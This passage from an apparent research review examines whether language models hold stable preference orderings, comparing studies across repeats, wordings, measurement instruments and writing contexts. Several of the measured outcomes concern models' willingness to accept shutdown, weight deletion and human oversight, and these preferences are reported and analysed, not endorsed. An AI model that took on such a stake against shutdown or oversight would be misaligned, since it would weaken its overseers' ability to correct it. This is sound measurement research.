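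The researchers also gave the models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes, simple statistical models that read a network's internal activity, to predict each outcome's score. In larger models, the probes came close to the accuracy of the scores fitted directly to the choices. This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the network had no other outcome to compare against. But a probe only shows that the information is present. The model may not use it when choosing, and the probe may be detecting something related, such as how pleasant the sentence sounds.

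Even if models have a stable ordering, developers can change it fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 10,196 questions to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on 2,550 other questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. One would expect this improvement on new questions if the answers share a common source, though the new questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions.

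Jee and Shaw provide a harder test of fit, because films are closer in appeal than a kayak and an asteroid strike. Their eight models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, produced more circular preferences than the largest models of Mazeika and colleagues. Many of their pairs also have very few answers, which adds noise. To account for this, Jee and Shaw simulated a chooser with a fixed scale for each model, using the model's fitted strengths and the same pairs. The simulated choosers had circular preferences in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent of triples, and every real model had them less often.

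That comparison somewhat favours the models, because at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer each time even when two films are almost tied, while the simulation treats a near-tie as a near coin flip. Held-out prediction is the better guide. The fitted strengths predicted between 68.9 and 83.0 per cent of unseen choices, which is 82 to 90 per cent of the highest accuracy that each model's own consistency would allow. One scale therefore accounts for most of the predictable choices, though some preferences may depend on the particular pair.

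### Repeats of the same question

The highest values of Kendall's W in this literature come from repeating one prompt. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* reports W for each of eleven models across 20 rankings of six themes. The values ranged from 0.656 for WizardLM-2 to 0.981 for DeepSeek V3, and eight models exceeded 0.90. The chance level for 20 rankings is 0.05. The models' average rankings of five of the themes also largely agreed with each other, with a W of 0.717.

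The researchers left out the sixth theme, agency, because every model always put it last. A fixed last place raises W so much that 20 rankings of six themes would give a W of about 0.46 even if the other five themes came in random order. If the within-model figures for WizardLM-2 and Nemotron-4 (0.728) include agency, they are therefore weaker evidence of a stable ordering than they appear.

Repeating one prompt twenty times tests only whether the ranking is stable across samples, so the ranking might change if the list were reordered. The researchers don't mention shuffling the list. Their table of definitions starts with social good, performance, and ethics and responsibility, followed by adaptive capacity, relational integration and agency. The models' average ranking follows the same order, except that ethics moves from third to first. If the prompt used the table's order, the models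 may have partly copied it.

Another part of the same paper makes it less likely that copying is the whole explanation. The researchers had 75 models rate two statements for each theme from 0 to 10, with the themes in a different sequence. The average ratings put the six themes in the same order as the average rankings, from 9.81 for ethics down to 1.79 for agency. This modestly supports an ordering that holds across two kinds of question. But the averages come from two different groups of models, so they don't show that any one model kept its ranking. The 376 people who did the same rating task also put agency last, so the models could be reproducing a common human opinion.

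Jee and Shaw repeated film comparisons ten times each at temperature zero and got the majority answer in 95.9 to 100 per cent of calls. In a more informative check, they built a new ranking in each of five runs of 4,000 choices each, and the rankings of the same model correlated at 0.831 to 0.925 on average. The pairs varied from run to run, so these correlations measure how much a model's ranking changes when researchers collect new data with the same wording.

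### Changes of wording

Rewording the prompt seems to have added little disagreement between rankings. The rankings from Jee and Shaw's three paraphrases, each also based on 4,000 choices, agreed about as well (correlations of 0.843 to 0.884) as those from two runs of one wording. Jee and Shaw tested the paraphrases on only the four larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues varied more features of the prompt but tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and odd spacing, rephrased the question, and replaced A and B with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed questions inside long software-engineering prompts. In each case they reported a high correlation between the fitted scores, compared with a baseline of random scores.

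A random baseline is easy to beat when the options differ so much. Suppose half the outcomes are good, with an average score of 1, and half are bad, with an average of −1. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated between two wordings. The two full sets of scores would still correlate at 0.8. A model could therefore produce a high correlation just by scoring good outcomes above bad ones under every wording.

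One of Mazeika and colleagues' results shows that their measure can detect change. When they told a model to answer as a particular politician, its scores as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its scores as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. This makes the high correlations between paraphrases more convincing. It also shows that one model can produce several orderings, as supporters of the role view would expect.

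The same difficulty arises with films. The models ranked films very differently when asked to recommend them to a general audience, so anyone who attributes an ordering to the model must explain why the "prefer" ranking is the model's own. That ranking may instead reflect knowledge of how people judge films. In a regression, Jee and Shaw explained 54 per cent of the variation in film scores from four facts: whether a film was on a critics' list or a box-office list, its era, its number of IMDb votes and its IMDb rating. The rating was the strongest predictor. They make no claim about internal dispositions.

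Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a sign of indifference between the options, which would make it compatible with a stable ordering. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. Averaging the two orders also made the scores better at predicting held-out choices across many models.

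These results fit indifference and ordinary position bias equally well. A bias towards the first option would also decide only the close cases, and averaging would also remove it. The difference hardly matters for estimating a ranking, but it does matter for the claim that "always A" is a learned way of expressing neutrality, which these tests don't establish.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested the broadest set of wording changes on current models. They chose changes that should not affect a genuine risk preference: the answer format, the order and presentation of the options, the request for reasoning, and the 68 rewritten prompts. They estimated the price that four models put on a single gamble, asking each question 50 times. The first column below gives the standard deviation across repeats, and the others give the largest difference between versions, all in tokens.

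| Model | Repeats | Structural variants | Semantic variants | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |

Rewording barely changed the prices given by three of the four models. The figures for structural and semantic variants cover only the 80 per cent of prices with the least variance, so they may leave out the wordings that moved a model most. They also cover the price of only one gamble, so they don't show how a model would rank different goods. Rewording is a milder test than changing the instrument, and Hung found much less agreement across instruments.

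### Calculation as a source of stability

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes per generation. Newer and larger models were generally more stable across repeats and across versions of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues had reported the same trend in older models. However, a capable current model can still be sensitive to presentation, as Claude Opus 5 was.

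As the OpenAI models became more stable, they also became more risk-neutral. The price of the gamble, whose expected value is 10 tokens, rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that always chose the higher expected value would get 9.49, because the scale offers only whole numbers of tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value. It is half of 20 however the question is worded, so a model that calculates it will give the same answer each time without having any particular attitude to risk.

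Early models behaved as this explanation predicts. They came closer to expected value when the prompt made the calculation easier, either by showing all the sums together or by asking for reasoning first. But in some realistic scenarios, where a low result triggered a stated consequence such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved models' prices by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, even though the models departed from expected value. In others, where a low result meant less of something, such as revenue, rewording moved prices by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that answers are stable when the scenario suggests a single rule, whether that rule is to maximise expected value or to avoid a disaster. They base this on three purpose-built scenarios of each kind.

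Someone who believes in a stable ordering could accept all of this, since a model that always follows one rule does have an ordering of the options the rule covers. But it is hard to know how far the rule extends. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly varied in the token task, but when Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, the discount it applied for risk grew from about 5 to 15 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to a discount of about 8 per cent. Both models would pass a rewording test at either end of that range, but the result would be a misleading guide to their attitude to risk at the other end.

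## The view that the question format produces the ranking

A model might rank six tasks in the same order under every paraphrase of "Which would you rather do?" but in a quite different order when it has to give up points for them. On this view, such a ranking depends on both the model and the kind of question. To test this, researchers have to ask the same models about the same options using several kinds of question.

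Earlier studies couldn't settle whether the question format produces the ranking. They disagreed about whether models have coherent preferences, but they also used different options and models, which could explain the disagreement. Hung kept the options and models the same and changed only how preferences were measured.

### Fifteen outcomes, five instruments

The options were 15 outcomes that might matter to a model's welfare, including shutdown, deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), human oversight, criticism, repetitive work, free time and memory across conversations. Each of eight models answered questions about every outcome in five instruments, with five repeats, which gave 11,400 scored answers.

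| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states | Utility from a Thurstonian fit |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to pick | Utility from a Thurstonian fit |
| Numerical ramp | Plays for points while an attached outcome grows more intense on a numbered scale | Level at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | Plays the same kind of game with the intensity given in words | Level at which it stops taking the points |
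| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

Hung oriented the scores so that a higher value always means the model is more willing to accept the outcome. If the instruments measured one preference, they should put the outcomes in similar orders. Averaged across the models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated with the numerical ramp at 0.01 and with the verbal ramp at −0.29. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a paper on measuring people's attitudes to uncertainty, cites a rule that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more, which is far above the correlation between forced choice and either ramp.

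The 0.99 agreement between self-prediction and forced choice is less impressive than it looks, because a model predicting its own choice between two states has to consider the same two states. Self-prediction is therefore close to a second run of the forced choice, and a researcher who had used only those two instruments would have reported near-perfect agreement.

### Dividing up the variance

Correlations between averages don't show whether each model keeps its own profile, meaning its pattern of scores across the 15 outcomes. Hung tested this with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It divides the variance in scores among its possible sources, such as the model, the instrument and chance.

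A utility and a logarithm of a rate have no common unit, so Hung first standardised each model's scores on each instrument. The method also requires a score in every cell, so Hung excluded three models with missing scores, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The examples in the table below are invented to show what each source of variance would look like.

| Source | Example | Variance | Share |
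|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every model accepts free time more readily than shutdown, on every instrument | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model and outcome | One model accepts oversight more readily than the others do, on every instrument | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Instrument and outcome | Every model accepts shutdown more readily on a ramp than in a forced choice | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | One model accepts oversight more readily than the others do in a forced choice, but less readily on a ramp | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
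| Repeats | A model answers the same question differently the second time | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The second and fourth rows concern differences between models. The second contains the differences that hold on every instrument, and the fourth contains those that depend on the instrument. The instrument-dependent share is

0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 0.876

which is Hung's headline figure of 87.6 per cent.

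Noise alone would push this share above zero, because a ramp score is based on only a handful of levels and a forced-choice score on only 30 comparisons. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered all five instruments from one fixed profile. The share averaged 0.278 across the simulations, was below 0.365 in 95 per cent of them, and reached 0.442 at most. The real share is about twice that maximum, so the simulated kind of noise can't explain it. It also stayed between 0.777 and 0.934 when Hung dropped any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes whose verbal scale graded something other than intensity.

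### How many instruments a claim would need

The same components give the generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in a measured profile that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-dependent variance by 5, and averaging over 25 answers divides the noise by 25:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

When one instrument is used once, nothing is averaged, so the coefficient is 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279), or 0.051. Repeating that instrument would shrink only the last term in the denominator, so the coefficient could not exceed 0.124 with any number of repeats.

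Adding instruments raises the coefficient more than adding repeats does. Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises it from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments from five to ten raises it to 0.516. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual thresholds as 0.80 for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. With five repeats each, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, assuming the new ones differ from one another about as much as the current five do. If the 33 added instruments were all versions of the forced choice, the scores would agree better, but this would not test whether they hold for other kinds of question.

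All of these figures concern what sets one model apart from the rest. But a preference can belong to a model even if every other model shares it, and the shared order in the first row of the table (0.1883) is nearly seven times as large as the model-specific part. To ask how well a single model's whole ordering holds up, one can count both as stable, and count both instrument-dependent components as unstable:

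(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

This version of the coefficient, which Hung does not report, is 0.21 for one instrument asked once, and it would reach 0.80 with about 11 instruments. So the data are more consistent with a stable ordering than the headline suggests, although most of that ordering is common to all five models and could come from similar training. Still, about 70 per cent of the variance in a model's ordering, leaving out noise, depends on the instrument.

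### The exception of human oversight

Hung also analysed each outcome separately. Human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, the only one above 0.80. Criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746) came next, and only one other outcome reached 0.50. The coefficient was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations. Anthropic has already made commitments about some of these outcomes, promising to keep the weights of retired models and letting some Claude models end distressing conversations.

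A high coefficient in the oversight result means that the same models come out as more willing than others to accept oversight on each instrument. It doesn't show that any one model always ranks oversight above, say, free time. The paper describes the result more loosely, as showing whether a model would rather keep or lose oversight.

A coefficient of zero can mean either that the differences between models change with the instrument or that the models' scores hardly differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one of the measured qualities had a low coefficient because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. For weight deletion, the first explanation fits better because the component for models and instruments together was 0.683, the largest of any outcome.

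With only five models, any single outcome's coefficient is very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, also calculated a coefficient from five models and got 0.251, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Hung reports no intervals. Human oversight's coefficient is the highest of 15, so some of its lead may be due to chance.

### Weaknesses in the experiment

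Hung worked alone during a research sprint in August 2026 and made all the main model calls in 102 minutes through one gateway. The experiment held wording and deployment context constant, so it can't show that the instrument matters more than wording does. Anyone who claims this is comparing the experiment with studies that used different options. Hung planned a behavioural task in which options carried a penalty or a reward, but did not build it in time.

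The main results also cover only the five models that answered readily. Standardising stretches a nearly flat profile to the same spread as a strong one, so small chance differences can look like preferences. Gemini gave an answer of exactly zero to 96 per cent of the exchange-rate questions but stayed in the main analysis, so its few other answers determined its whole profile on that instrument. The headline result doesn't depend on this case, since it stayed high without Gemini and without the exchange rate.

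The negative correlations may also be the result of a mistake. Both involve the verbal ramp, for which Hung had to write new wording for pleasant outcomes, and Hung acknowledges that some scores could run in the wrong direction. An error across the whole verbal ramp seems unlikely, because it correlated with the numerical ramp at 0.86. An error in a few outcomes is possible, but it would not explain why forced choice and the numerical ramp, which had no new wording of this kind, correlated at 0.01.

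### Trade-offs as the stakes rise

The numerical ramp comes from an earlier experiment in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025). A model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings an unwelcome consequence, such as a shutdown or a period of human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. If the model cares about the consequence, it should take the 3 points at low intensities and give them up at high ones. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time.

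Pairing eight models with six consequences gave 48 combinations, each with 50 answers per intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations, but only 5 (10.4 per cent) met the criteria for a coherent trade-off. Of these, one was gradual (Gemini 2.5 Pro and restricted capabilities) and four were sharp switches. Another 17 combinations counted as weak, and 26 showed no trade-off. This seems to contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who had found coherent preferences in forced choices.

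Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer at every intensity in all six games, which the classification counts as no trade-off. Such a model might have no preferences, or it might be consistently following the instruction to maximise points. The "weak" class also includes large changes. In 11 of its 17 combinations, the share of answers going to the model's main choice varied by more than 70 percentage points across intensities. These were classed as weak because the change was irregular, but with 50 answers per level, a real, gradual shift can easily show a dip by chance.

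Small changes to the game could also move a model's threshold. Telling GPT-4o that this was the final round lowered its switching point for oversight from 7.34 to 3.82, although oversight should matter less in the final round to a model saving its strength for later ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switching point hardly changed. *Beyond Mimicry* also describes a 2024 experiment by Geoff Keeling and colleagues, in which GPT-4o gave up points to avoid pain when the pain's intensity was given as a number, but not when it was described in words.

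Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the strength of the outcomes in a forced choice. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and by a second model, 100 of these seven-step ladders remained. The tested models then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement, so the outcome's win rate should never fall from one step to the next stronger one.

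It often did fall, and only 41.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's curves passed. With reasoning switched on, so that the model worked through the question before answering, 58.6 per cent did. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5.4 Nano, went from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, while the middle one, Mini, had the best results in both settings (54.1 and 74.3 per cent). The test is strict in that a single small dip fails a whole curve, but lenient in that a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes with a flat line of zeros. The large effect of reasoning is the clearer finding, and it means that a researcher's choice of whether to allow reasoning changes how coherent the same model appears.

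### Scales, neutral answers and free text

Rating scales raise the same problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Listing the answer options in reverse order, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

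The researchers next compared two question formats, using pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. In one format, the models chose the preferred letter in each pair, and in the other they rated each letter by itself. The results differed significantly for three of six value dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also made a significant difference for three dimensions, with larger effects. People also judge things differently when they compare them side by side than when they see them one at a time.

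Khan and colleagues also revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forces a preference, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced unequal values, as before. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so lives from all 11 countries received equal values.

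On this view, the ranking of countries was largely a product of the forced choice. Any report of such a ranking should therefore mention that the model had no neutral option. But the result with a neutral option doesn't show that the model is indifferent. GPT-4o may have learned that equality is the proper answer to a question about the value of lives, in which case it would give that answer when allowed to, whatever it chose when forced to pick a country. Since each pair appeared in both orders, a simple bias towards the first option would have cancelled out in the forced version, so something else must have made the countries unequal. The data are consistent both with the neutral option hiding a weak leaning and with the forced choice creating one.

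Free-text answers let a model avoid the question. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to choose between tasks from a set of twelve, once in free text and once in a structured format that required a pick. In free text, both often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. The strength of their preferences also differed between the formats, sometimes by more than noise would explain. Every task still stayed on the same side of the baseline, the option of doing nothing. This was an easy test, because five of the tasks were plainly harmful, such as planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, and five were pleasant, such as writing a short poem.

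*PriceBench* (2026) found a similar pattern where the options were closer. It tests models that book on a customer's behalf and weigh price, quality and brand. It tried four prompt changes on six models, including putting records in a data format, reordering the attributes and asking the model to reason first. These changed how sharply a model chose between options but not the direction of its preferences. Scores fitted to choices between two options also correctly predicted 42 to 52 per cent of choices among five, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But all of these tasks ask the model to pick an offer, so they are more similar to one another than a forced choice is to a ramp.

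Findings in the wider literature differ on how forced choice affects models' answers. Didenko and colleagues review three studies. In one, answers became almost random after a correction for order and label effects. In another, cultural leanings grew stronger when models could answer freely. The third found that models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions, which would be hard to explain if format always overwhelmed preference.

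### Whether the instruments measure the same thing

Supporters of a stable ordering can reply that different instruments may measure different things. A person may say she would hate to work night shifts and still take them for slightly higher pay. Her statement and her choice conflict only if one assumes that both measure the same quantity. In the ramps, the prompt instructs the model to maximise its points, so its stopping point depends on how strictly it follows instructions as well as on what it prefers. An exchange rate can be measured only if the model accepts that the two outcomes can be traded. A correlation of 0.01 between forced choice and a ramp could therefore arise even if the model has a stable preference that one of them measures well.

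Research on people gives this reply some support. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of attitudes to risk. Depending on the measure, people said how willing they were to take risks, reported how often they did risky things, or chose between gambles. Agreement between the measures was low. Few people would conclude from this that nobody has any attitude to risk, but Bagaïni and colleagues do question whether the measures capture one underlying trait. The comparison with people is therefore a defence of the models, but also a reason to doubt broad claims about human risk preference.

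Noise explains some of the human disagreement. The review puts reliability at 0.61 for self-reported willingness and 0.25 for the gambling tasks. Measures this noisy could correlate at no more than about 0.39 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.25) even if they captured the same trait. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) warns that simply comparing how often people choose an option under two procedures may be a poor test of whether their preferences differ. Hung's simulations address this problem by including noisy answers and the different scoring methods, and they still produce much more agreement than the real models did.

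If a ramp and a forced choice measure different things, as the reply holds, a researcher has to say in advance which of them measures preference, and why. Otherwise, the researcher can blame any disagreement on whichever instrument gave the less welcome answer. The reply also doesn't justify calling a forced-choice ranking "the model's preferences" without naming the instrument. So far, the evidence supports a moderate version of the format view. The instrument has a large influence on the order but does not produce all of it, since some of the order holds across all five of Hung's instruments.

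A model might also have more than one preference ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that circular choices arise when answers from several consistent orderings are mixed. They fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to repeated pairwise choices by seven models on four tasks, and the mixture often explained the inconsistencies better than a single scale did. Changing the question format might then change which ordering a model uses, but repeated pairwise choices alone can't show whether it does.

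## The view that preferences belong to a role or context

If a model has several preference orderings, its current role may determine which one it uses, so that it returns to the same ordering whenever it returns to that role. On this view, preferences belong to the model in a particular role, and a ranking collected by asking a question without context describes its preferences in only one of many roles.

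The role view predicts that a model's ranking will change when its job changes, even if the question stays the same, whereas the format view ties such changes to the kind of question.

### Five writing jobs

The largest test of the role view is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, in which Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models: two Llama models, a Qwen model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the five contexts, the prompt first gave the model a writing task, such as a news article or a vlog script, then presented two options and told it to write the piece and choose between them. The fifth, neutral context had no writing task. Models could write up to 768 tokens before answering. No prompt told a model to be someone else, so the change is subtler than asking it to answer as Donald Trump.

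In the first study, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were closer to fact, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices made in each pair of contexts. Of these 300 comparisons, 37 per cent showed a significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing a vlog script and lower than usual in the neutral context.

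The second study used 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues. Rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, which is unsurprising for a list that ranges from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Most changes were between outcomes of the same kind, such as saving lives in different regions, but a few affected comparisons that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked stopping an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death in a region, for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

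Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's score by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio averaged 2.47 across the models, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. For money and human life, the ratio was about 1.9, so the amount of money a model treated as equal to a life could nearly double depending on the kind of text it was writing.

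These ratios can exaggerate the change in preference. Suppose saving a life scores 2 in every context, while saving 100 bees scores 0.2 in one and 0.1 in another. The exchange rate doubles from 10 to 20, but if both outcomes have a variance of 0.5, the share of the time the model chooses the life rises only from 96.4 to 97.1 per cent. Comparing the most extreme of five contexts also raises the ratio, and the typical ratio between two contexts was 1.55. When Trhlik and colleagues had the Qwen model answer without reasoning first, its median ratio fell from 2.33 to 1.36. They did not measure how much paraphrasing alone changes the exchange rates, so it is unknown how much of the 2.47 is due to context.

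A separate part of the study reports Kendall's W for a different kind of ranking. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts across the same five contexts, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. The researchers then ranked the models on each emotion and trait within each context. Agreement among the five rankings ranged from W = 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise, where chance would give 0.20. The mean was 0.66, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of contexts.

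This W compares models with one another, so it does not measure how any one model orders its options. On average, 19.8 per cent of the variance in scores came from the interaction of model and context, meaning that changing the context affected some models differently from others. That share also includes noise, because the analysis used only one average score for each model in each context. The differences behind the rankings were also tiny, with half of the average scores within 0.3 percentage points of those for a set of reference texts.

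### The same payoffs in another setting

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, models played a version of the dictator game in which one player offers another a share of a pot of money. If the other player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a player who only wants money should offer nothing. The model divides the pot with the user ("between us") in one prompt, plays as "Player A" in a game described in the third person in another, and advises Player A in a third. The table gives the offers implied by the paper's regressions, as percentages of the pot.

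| Model | Plays, first person | Plays, third person | Advises Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 15.9 | 43.7 | 0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29.2 | 51.2 | 5.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4 | 44.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Phi 4 | 53.9 | 44.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low offers in the last column may be an effect of the role, since an adviser should look after the client, or the models may simply be following an instruction, since only that prompt adds a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. The first two columns are easier to compare because neither prompt includes the reminder. Switching from first to third person raised the offers of both Mistral models by more than 20 points, lowered Maverick's by 18 and hardly changed Scout's. The switch also changes the counterpart from the user to a stranger called Player B.

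Cook and colleagues then presented the game as other situations with the same payoffs. In one, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader gets the full market price. Both Llama 4 models now offered nothing. In two scenarios about cutting a tenant's rent, one of which asks for a prediction instead of a decision, OLMo 2's answers fell from about half to 22 and 6 per cent. Not every model became more selfish. Phi 4 still gave an acquaintance a 53 per cent discount on yen, and Gemma 3, which had offered nothing in the original game, cut rent by 12 to 13 per cent.

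Two situations can have the same payoffs and still call for different behaviour. Many people would share a windfall with a stranger but sell currency at the market price, and doing both would not seem inconsistent. The models may also have recognised the original game. Phi 4 justified its offer by stating that people commonly accept 40 to 50 per cent. Acceptance matters to the first player in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game the first player loses nothing if the other refuses. Part of the apparent fairness may therefore come from misapplying a known result from economics, which the model no longer does when the game is presented as a currency trade.

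Giving a model an identity had less effect than changing the situation. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional identities, with details such as age, job and home town. Identity explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6 per cent in the other models'. A Mistral model playing an accountant called Kathleen still offered 45 per cent and justified the offer in accounting terms.

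### Telling a context effect from noise and from format

If rankings differ between contexts, the cause could still be noise or an accident of phrasing. To attribute the difference to the context, a researcher needs to show that rankings agree closely across repeats and paraphrases within each context, and clearly less between contexts. The difference should also recur under new wordings and instruments. If a model ranks explaining fractions higher as a tutor than as a negotiator in a forced choice, it should also give up more points for that task as a tutor in a ramp.

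The last requirement separates the role view from the format view. Suppose the researcher with six tasks adds two roles, tutor and negotiator, and collects rankings in both with a forced choice and a ramp. The tutor's two rankings correlate at 0.8, while the tutor's and negotiator's forced-choice rankings correlate at only 0.3. The order then depends on the role. If the two correlations were reversed, it would depend mainly on the format. If both were low but repeats of each prompt agreed well, each combination of role and format would have its own ranking, and neither view alone would explain the results.

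The country rankings come closest to passing. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger Llama model with reworded prompts, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Rankings from the two wordings of a context correlated at 0.985 on average, compared with 0.924 for rankings from different contexts. The differences between contexts also largely reappeared. The next table shows the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones on the four questions of taste. Higher numbers favour the North, up to 7.5.

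| Context | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The neutral and news contexts swapped order, but the vlog script was far below the rest both times. The vlog script also reduced the gap when the model had to answer without reasoning, from 3.35 in the neutral context to 2.38. That drop is about half as large as the drop with reasoning, so some of the effect seems to build up as the model writes in the vlog's style.

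This is good evidence that the vlog effect is more than noise, at least for one model and one set of questions. Every version was a forced choice, so nobody has shown that the effect also appears when preferences are measured another way. The outcome study has no reworded version, so its significance tests can't separate the effect of a context from the effect of the particular sentence that introduced it.

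The Federal Reserve data are further from meeting the standard. Most of the dictator-game scenarios have a single wording, so an odd phrase could account for any one result. A second experiment by Cook and colleagues shows low agreement within a context. Models received a series of wage offers and could accept one or wait, and the researchers used the lowest acceptable wage to estimate a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for more patient agents. Presenting the problem as a job search instead of the sale of an asset raised the estimate by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. But even with the same model and scenario, the estimates usually had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the wages and benefits varied, much more than if the model had a fixed level of patience in each context.

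Even data that met the whole standard would fit a single ordering of more precisely described options. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and wine in the evening has one set of preferences about both drinks and times of day. Similarly, a model could always prefer whatever suits its current job. This explanation is informative only if it predicts in advance which options will move up or down the ranking. The role view is similarly uninformative if every new prompt counts as a new role, because it can then explain any result. For a fair test, researchers therefore have to settle the list of contexts before collecting the rankings.

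### Model, instance and persona

If the ordering of preferences changes with the context, it is unclear what the preferences belong to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes several candidates. The model is the function defined by a network's architecture and weights, and is the same in every conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A persona is a character with a particular set of dispositions, such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present by default. These candidates can also be combined, so that a preference belongs to a persona within one conversation or to the same persona across all of a model's conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions further candidates, including a lineage of models and a complete system with the software around it.

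Researchers usually ask each pairwise question in a separate conversation, so each instance makes only one choice. A ranking built from thousands of these choices must therefore describe something that many instances share, which could be the model or a persona, rather than any single instance.

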